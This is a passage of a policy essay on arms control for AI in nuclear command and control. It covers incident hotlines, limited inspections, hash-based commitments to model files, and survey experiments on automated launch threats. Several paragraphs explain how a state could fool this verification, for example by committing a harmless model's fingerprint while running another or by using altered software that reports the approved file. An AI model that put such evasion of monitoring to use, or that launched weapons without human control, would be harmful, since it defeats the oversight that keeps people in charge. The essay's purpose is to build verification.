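**Incident notices.** A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A modern notice could state when the false alarm happened, what the forces did and whether AI contributed, but it should leave out what caused the software's error. Su and colleagues propose hotlines for incidents involving AI, and think they could be especially useful between India and Pakistan, which fought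 a short conflict in May 2025 while many AI-generated fakes circulated.

A state can lie in a notice, and an attacker might even send one to explain away real missiles. Officers who receive a notice should therefore recheck their own sensors and keep watching them.

Meetings between experts from different states can settle what needs to be verified, although they cannot verify it themselves. Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to work out which features of AI they find destabilising and how the risks differ between command functions. This would also answer Russia's complaint that nobody has defined "human control".

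The host could demonstrate its human procedures by setting up a training room and letting foreign officers choose a scenario from a sealed set. The officers would watch whether the crew opened the second display when the software reported an attack. A host would send its best crew, so the demonstration would show that a crew can follow the procedure, but not that crews usually do. The visitors would also learn roughly how long a crew takes to judge a warning, which is useful to anyone planning an attack, so the host could add random delays to hide the timing.

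At the end of 1999, Russian officers sat beside Americans at a base in Colorado and watched missile-warning data together, because both countries worried that the millennium bug would disrupt their computers. The Americans controlled what appeared on the screens. A visit to check AI could be similarly limited, with inspectors allowed to confirm only that each duty officer had a display fed directly by a sensor. The host could still rearrange the room before the inspectors arrived. Short-notice visits would be more convincing but would worry the host more, and such visits seem unlikely for years because relations are now so poor.

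Incident notices and shared test standards seem the best places to start, because they require no access to the system. One government could also start alone, as Bush did in 1991. It could publish its test method and results and challenge others to match them.

Su and colleagues describe another approach, which is to regulate what forces do rather than the software they use. They model it on two agreements between Washington and Moscow, one from 1972 on avoiding dangerous incidents at sea and one from 1989 on avoiding them between their armed forces. A similar agreement might forbid a country to send up its bombers based only on an AI assessment. A rival could see the bombers move but would still have to ask why. Su and colleagues also suggest banning autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. They think a ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that could carry either nuclear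 or conventional weapons, since a government could otherwise call a nuclear drone conventional.

### A fingerprint for a model

Cryptography offers a way to check a model without revealing it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 letters and digits. The string works like a fingerprint because changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. Trying at random would take around 10³⁸ attempts.

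Suppose country A uses a model to help with missile warning and country B wants some assurance about it. They could proceed as follows:

1. In January, A combines the model file with a long secret random number and computes the fingerprint of the two together. The random number prevents B from guessing. Without it, B could compute the fingerprint of every publicly available model and see whether one matched.
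2. A gives the fingerprint to B and keeps the file and the number secret. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because A can no longer change the file without B being able to tell.
3. In November the model raises a false alarm, and A's bombers start their engines. A says that the software mistook a falling rocket body for a missile.
4. A brings the file and the random number to a room containing a computer that both sides trust. The computer works out the fingerprint and reports only whether it matches January's.
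5. If it does, the two sides feed the computer a recording of the event and see whether the model makes the same mistake.

Finding a computer that both sides trust is difficult, because A fears that B's machine would copy the file and B fears that A's would report a false match. They could buy two identical machines, pick one at random for the check, and let B take the other home to dismantle. A would then keep or destroy the machine that had held its model.

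A match proves that the file in the room is the one A committed to in January. After an incident, this would rule out the possibility that A had created an innocent-looking model in October to support its story. But a match would not show whether the model was any good, or whether A's command centre ever used it. A could have deposited the fingerprint of a harmless model and run another. It could also have deposited ten fingerprints and presented whichever file suited it best, so the two countries would need a rule of one numbered deposit for each declared system.

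Even if inspectors watched the file being taken directly from a working machine, altered software could supply the approved file while the machine ran something else. The US Air Force can compare its nuclear software bit by bit because its own staff can examine the machines. A foreign inspector would need hardware that could reliably report what it was running, and B would have to trust whoever made that hardware. Ansari argues that such hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. A government might accept that standard, which international nuclear inspectors also apply to seals.

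The fingerprint should cover the model's instructions and settings as well as its weights, since a change to any of them could alter its behaviour. Each update would need a new deposit, so B would see how often A changed its software. A burst of new deposits during a crisis might alarm B more than having no deposits at all.

### Would anyone want to cheat?

A government might secretly automate part of its command system to react faster, or to make sure it could retaliate if its leaders were dead. It might also automate openly, to frighten an adversary. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but it is easier to believe if a computer would carry it out automatically. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws his steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve.

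In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether such a threat would work. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin was threatening to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version, people keep control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russia has switched on an AI system that will launch automatically when its sensors detect such an attack. The first experiment's wording stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Later experiments dropped that sentence, which made the difference between the two versions less stark.

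| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | About 39 per cent either way |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower if automated | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower if automated |
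| Expected risk of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher if automated | Higher if automated | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for the ordinary threat. Automation did not make people see Russia as noticeably more threatening or want more military spending, so it had smaller drawbacks for the threatening side than Schwartz and Horowitz had expected.

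The politicians thought Russia equally likely to use nuclear weapons in both versions but, oddly, were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate when nobody could bargain with the other side. They may instead have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Both explanations are guesses, because there were only 117 respondents and each saw both versions.

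The experiments are reasonable evidence that a leader could be tempted to make such a threat, but they leave out the hardest part, which is convincing the other side that the system is on. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was. In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO, and it might be bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz think even an uncertain claim could add to the pressure.

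A leader who automated for this reason would want the world to know, so discovering the broken promise wouldn't require inspectors. Inspectors could instead expose a bluff by confirming that people were still in control, but a bluffing leader would presumably refuse to let them in, just as Russia refused inspections in 2022. Secret automation for speed or retaliation is much harder to detect, and these experiments provide no evidence about how tempting it is.

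*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that the Soviet Perimeter system was essentially defensive. Some American writers want a similar system for the United States. A pledge of human control would have to be clear about such systems, because a government could sincerely believe that its own system was a safeguard.

### Is there time to agree on anything?

Perry World House argues that states should make agreements now because armed forces absorb AI slowly. The centre says a military gains little from a new model until it has changed its training, doctrine and routines to use it. NORAD's long wait for new computers after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 supports this.

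The argument applies better to large warning systems than to small tools. The analyst whose chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo did not have to wait for a new command network. Officers could come to depend on such tools before any government lists them as part of nuclear command. The Pentagon's instruction to its staff to favour speed may also shorten the delay.

Slow adoption also doesn't help if diplomacy is slower. Perry World House accepts that governments like to keep their options open while a technology is new, and that an agreement would now have to suit three major nuclear powers with unresolved disputes. The technical checks will also take time. Ansari cites estimates that meters built into AI chips would need between 18 months and four years of development, then another four years to become common enough to rely on.

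Opportunities for arms control may still arise unexpectedly. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by making its rivals less sure what it will do. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may then want a lightly monitored agreement as insurance, while rivals that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive checks. The 1991 pledges came weeks after a failed coup in Moscow. Bush could act quickly partly because his promises did not depend on new technology or a long negotiation.

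Incident notices, common definitions and a ban on fully automated launch do not depend on them either. States would also find these measures easiest to accept now, before crews have built their routines around the software and commanders have a reason to defend it.
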